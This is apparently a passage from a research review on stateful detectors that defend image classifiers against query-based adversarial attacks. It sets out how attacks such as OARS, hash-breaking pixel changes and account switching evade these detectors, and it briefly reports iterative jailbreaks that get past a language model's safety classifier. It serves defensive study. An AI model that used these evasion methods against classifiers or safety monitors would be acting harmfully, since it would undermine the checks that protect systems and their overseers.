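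On CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector flagged less than 2% of the queries from the same attacks, and attackers who kept switching accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. That share is low because the detector resets after each detection and needs 51 similar queries to flag another. The comparison also leaves out the cost of new accounts, which Chen and colleagues had considered the main defence.

Blacklight also held up against attackers who added noise, rotated images or took larger steps. In the hardest test, the attacker knew everything except the salt and changed just enough pixels in each query to avoid a match. The changes exceeded the perturbation limit after 533 queries, and Li and colleagues called the attack impractical. Their conclusion would be right for an attack that takes thousands of queries, but some newer attacks need far fewer.

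### Learning how far apart to stay

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, realised that an attacker can infer from each rejection that the last query was too similar to an earlier one. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), uses this information to adjust existing attacks so that their queries are less similar to one another.

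When an attack needs noisy copies of an image, OARS sends a few at one noise level and counts the rejections. If too many are rejected, it raises the noise; otherwise it lowers it. This binary search soon finds roughly the lowest noise level at which the detector accepts enough queries. The attack then continues at that level, replacing any rejected query with a new random one. OARS tunes the size of each step, and the point at which a boundary search stops, in the same way.

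The table gives success rates against Blacklight on 100 images per dataset, with the average number of queries for successful attacks in brackets. Without modification, every attack scored 0%.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Goal | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probabilities | Chosen label | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Probabilities | Any wrong label | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
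| HopSkipJump | Label only | Chosen label | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | Label only | Chosen label | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Label only | Any wrong label | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | Label only | Any wrong label | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

The attacker didn't know the salt, the hash settings, or even which detector was running. Blacklight made some attacks more expensive. NES, which needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, had to send about 70% more. But at the prices of commercial services, those extra queries cost less than a dollar per image, and the largest extra cost was about $18.

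Feng and colleagues evaded the 2019 detector without OARS, using ordinary attacks that succeeded on 98% to 100% of images with 2 to 21 accounts. The settings were easier than in the original tests, since some attacks could aim for any wrong label and some had access to probabilities. But SurFree, which uses only labels, needed just 146 queries and three accounts. The attacker never had to reconstruct the secret encoder, so the calculation about bits per account didn't apply.

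Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by loosening its definition of a match, which raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. They also considered hiding rejections by returning random labels. An attacker could detect the randomness by repeating queries, and a wrong random label on an unaltered image would give the attacker a misclassification without altering the image.

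### Stateful detectors in 2026

Simpler methods have since evaded Blacklight. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, changed one randomly chosen value in each run of pixels by one full rounding step, which changes nearly every hash. On a CIFAR-10 image this means about 154 changes of 50 levels each, with an $L_2$ length of about 2.4. They combined this method with the boundary attack and evaded Blacklight with much less probing than OARS needs. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports another label-only attack that evades Blacklight, although Blacklight caught competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time.

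Lee, Fang and Chang also built a new detector. It adds secret randomness to the rounding, so the attacker can't predict which changes will alter a match. Once it has collected at least 15 similar queries, it checks the probabilities the classifier gave them. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so these probabilities tend to drift, while those of harmless similar images should vary without a pattern. This second check allows the matching to be more sensitive without causing many more false alarms.

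Lee, Fang and Chang mixed attack queries with ordinary images and frames from surveillance cameras. On ImageNet, the new detector caught essentially all the attack queries, and 6% of the queries it flagged were harmless. Blacklight caught 91%, and 42% of the queries it flagged were harmless, mostly camera frames. They report that the OARS attack also failed, because the noise it needed to avoid detection ruined the attack.

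This is the best evidence that hidden randomness can help, but it comes from the detector's designers. An attack could also succeed during the wait for 15 queries. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the Square attack with simple image transformations fooled a CIFAR-10 network 33% of the time in an average of two queries. An attacker who knew about the second check might also shuffle the queries or add decoys to hide the drift.

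Stateful detectors for text can also be evaded. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found that a stateful detector stopped nearly all unmodified attacks on a language model's safety classifier, but adapted attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time.

### Secrecy and query limits need each other

Hiding the encoder has the clearest measured benefit of any form of secrecy, since it forces the attacker to rely on transfer or queries. But a decision-only attack gets around it unless similar queries are limited. A query limit alone also fails, because an attacker who has the network's weights can do the whole search offline and submit only the finished image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector fails if someone steals or reconstructs the model, and that it can't detect transfer attacks that send no exploratory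 queries.

None of this favours distance scores in particular. A stateful detector compares queries with one another, so it would protect a classifier guarded by MSP just as well as one guarded by a Mahalanobis distance. The attacks on Blacklight only had to keep each query far from the previous ones. Adding a distance score might make the search harder, because each query would also have to stay close to known data.
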